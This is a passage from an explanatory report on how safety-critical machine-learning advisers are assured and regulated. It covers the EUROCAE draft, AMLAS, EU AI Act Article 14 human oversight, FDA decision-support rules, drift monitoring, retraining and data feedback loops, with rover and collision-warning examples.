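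The 2025 draft of the first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before use. Reinforcement learning will have to wait for a later edition, and EUROCAE plans to finish an analysis of what is missing for it in June 2027.

The draft also covers nothing stricter than *development assurance level* (DAL) C. The levels run from A, the strictest, to E, depending largely on the consequences of a failure. A function whose failure could be catastrophic on a large airliner needs level A, so developers couldn't use the first edition for it. But EUROCAE notes that the same kind of failure may require only level C on many light aircraft. The standard could therefore cover some functions whose failure would kill the people on board.

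Finally, the draft leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE plans to address in a separate report. This is a large omission for advice to pilots, though it matters little for advice to machines.

### AMLAS, the EU AI Act and the FDA

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published the AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It guides developers through six stages: scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a matching piece of the assurance argument.

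For a rock detector, developers might start from the danger that the rover tips over and derive a requirement, such as finding 99.9% of rocks above 20 centimetres at a distance of ten metres. The requirement determines what the training images must include, for example rocks in low sunlight. AMLAS doesn't supply the 99.9%, so the developers have to justify it. For an adviser that only ranks paths, the first stage may matter most, because it may show that the learned part has almost no safety requirements. In that case, most of the effort should go into the checker.

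Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of *high-risk* systems to design them so that their overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, including safety components in electricity supply and road traffic, and the later date to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

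Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but the Act obliges the EU to take its requirements into account in aviation rules. EASA proposed NPA 2025-07 in response.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from the opposite question, which is when software needs no approval. By law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
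- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The AI systems for mammograms and colonoscopy fail the first condition, so the FDA regulates such systems as devices. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains how it interprets the conditions. The last condition is hard to meet for urgent decisions, because a doctor with seconds to act has no time to review the advice. The January 2026 revision of the guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate.

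The FDA's last condition resembles EASA's principle for tools but is much weaker, because it requires only that the doctor be able to review the output, whereas EASA's exemption depends on someone verifying it. Article 14 similarly requires that a person can override the system, which doesn't establish that they will when they should.

Developers could plant wrong recommendations in a realistic trial and count how many the users catch. If an adviser is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and users miss 40 of 100 planted errors, about one decision in 2,500 will go wrong. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who know they are in a trial tend to pay more attention, but it is better evidence than the presence of an "override" button.

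### When the world changes after approval

Approval is based on a system's past performance, but conditions can change while the model stays the same, which engineers call *drift*. On a rover, dust builds up on the cameras and the wheels wear down. In a power grid, customers install batteries and change when they use electricity. EASA suggests that authorities ask developers how they will detect drift, falling performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service.

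One simple signal is how often the checker rejects the adviser's first choice. Suppose it normally rejects 5%, and dust raises this to 8%. After 100 decisions, the engineers would expect eight rejections instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 1,000 decisions, they would expect 80 instead of 50, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But rejections reveal only the errors the checker can detect. If dust hides rocks from the map, the checker may reject fewer paths than before, and the adviser will seem to have improved. The engineers also need a measurement that doesn't depend on the map. For example, they can compare the tilt the checker predicted with the tilt the rover's sensors recorded during the drive. If the differences grow, the map is getting worse.

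### Retraining the adviser

Retraining produces a new adviser, and how much of the old evidence still applies depends on the adviser's authority. If the rover's adviser only ranks paths and the checker stays the same, most of the rover's safety argument still holds. The earlier results on reliability and efficiency no longer apply, nor does the measured share of errors that the checker misses, because the new adviser may make different errors.

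An update can also introduce new mistakes even if it improves accuracy on average. Suppose the old adviser is right in 9,500 of 10,000 test cases and the new one in 9,700. The new one could still be wrong in 120 cases that the old one got right. If users have learned to trust the advice in those cases, the update may cause accidents that the old version wouldn't have. Developers should therefore examine each case that got worse.

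Requiring full approval for every update would discourage developers from fixing known faults. The FDA therefore accepts a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and the tests each must pass. A change that stays within the approved plan needs no new application. The AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the developer specified in the original assessment. In the draft of ED-324, SAE International and EUROCAE rule out all learning during operation.

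### Advice that changes its own data

Retraining is riskier when the new data come from a system that was already following the advice. Suppose seven in ten paths over dark sand are passable, but the first two that the rover tries are not. The adviser moves dark sand to the bottom of its ranking. This advice is still soft, but it has nearly the same effect as a ban because the rover rarely drives there again. Retraining on the rover's own drives then preserves the mistake, because they provide few new data to correct it.

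Successful warnings distort the data in a different way. Suppose a collision avoidance system issues 100 advisories, ten of which prevent a collision. If every pilot complies, the records show 100 advisories and no collisions. A developer who labels an advisory as false whenever no collision followed would count 100 false alarms instead of 90, and a system trained on those labels would learn not to issue advisories in the ten encounters where they were needed.

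Both problems have partial remedies. The rover's engineers can run the checker on paths that the rover did not take. This takes only computing time, but it shows only whether the checker would pass them. They can also let the rover occasionally drive a low-ranked path that the checker has passed, though this slows the drive. For the collision warnings, developers can use the recorded positions and speeds to simulate what would have happened if the pilot had flown straight on.

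All of these remedies require records of what the adviser recommended, what the planner or person did, and what the alternatives were. Many systems store only the final action and its result. Developers have to decide to keep the rest before the system enters service, because they can't reconstruct it later.
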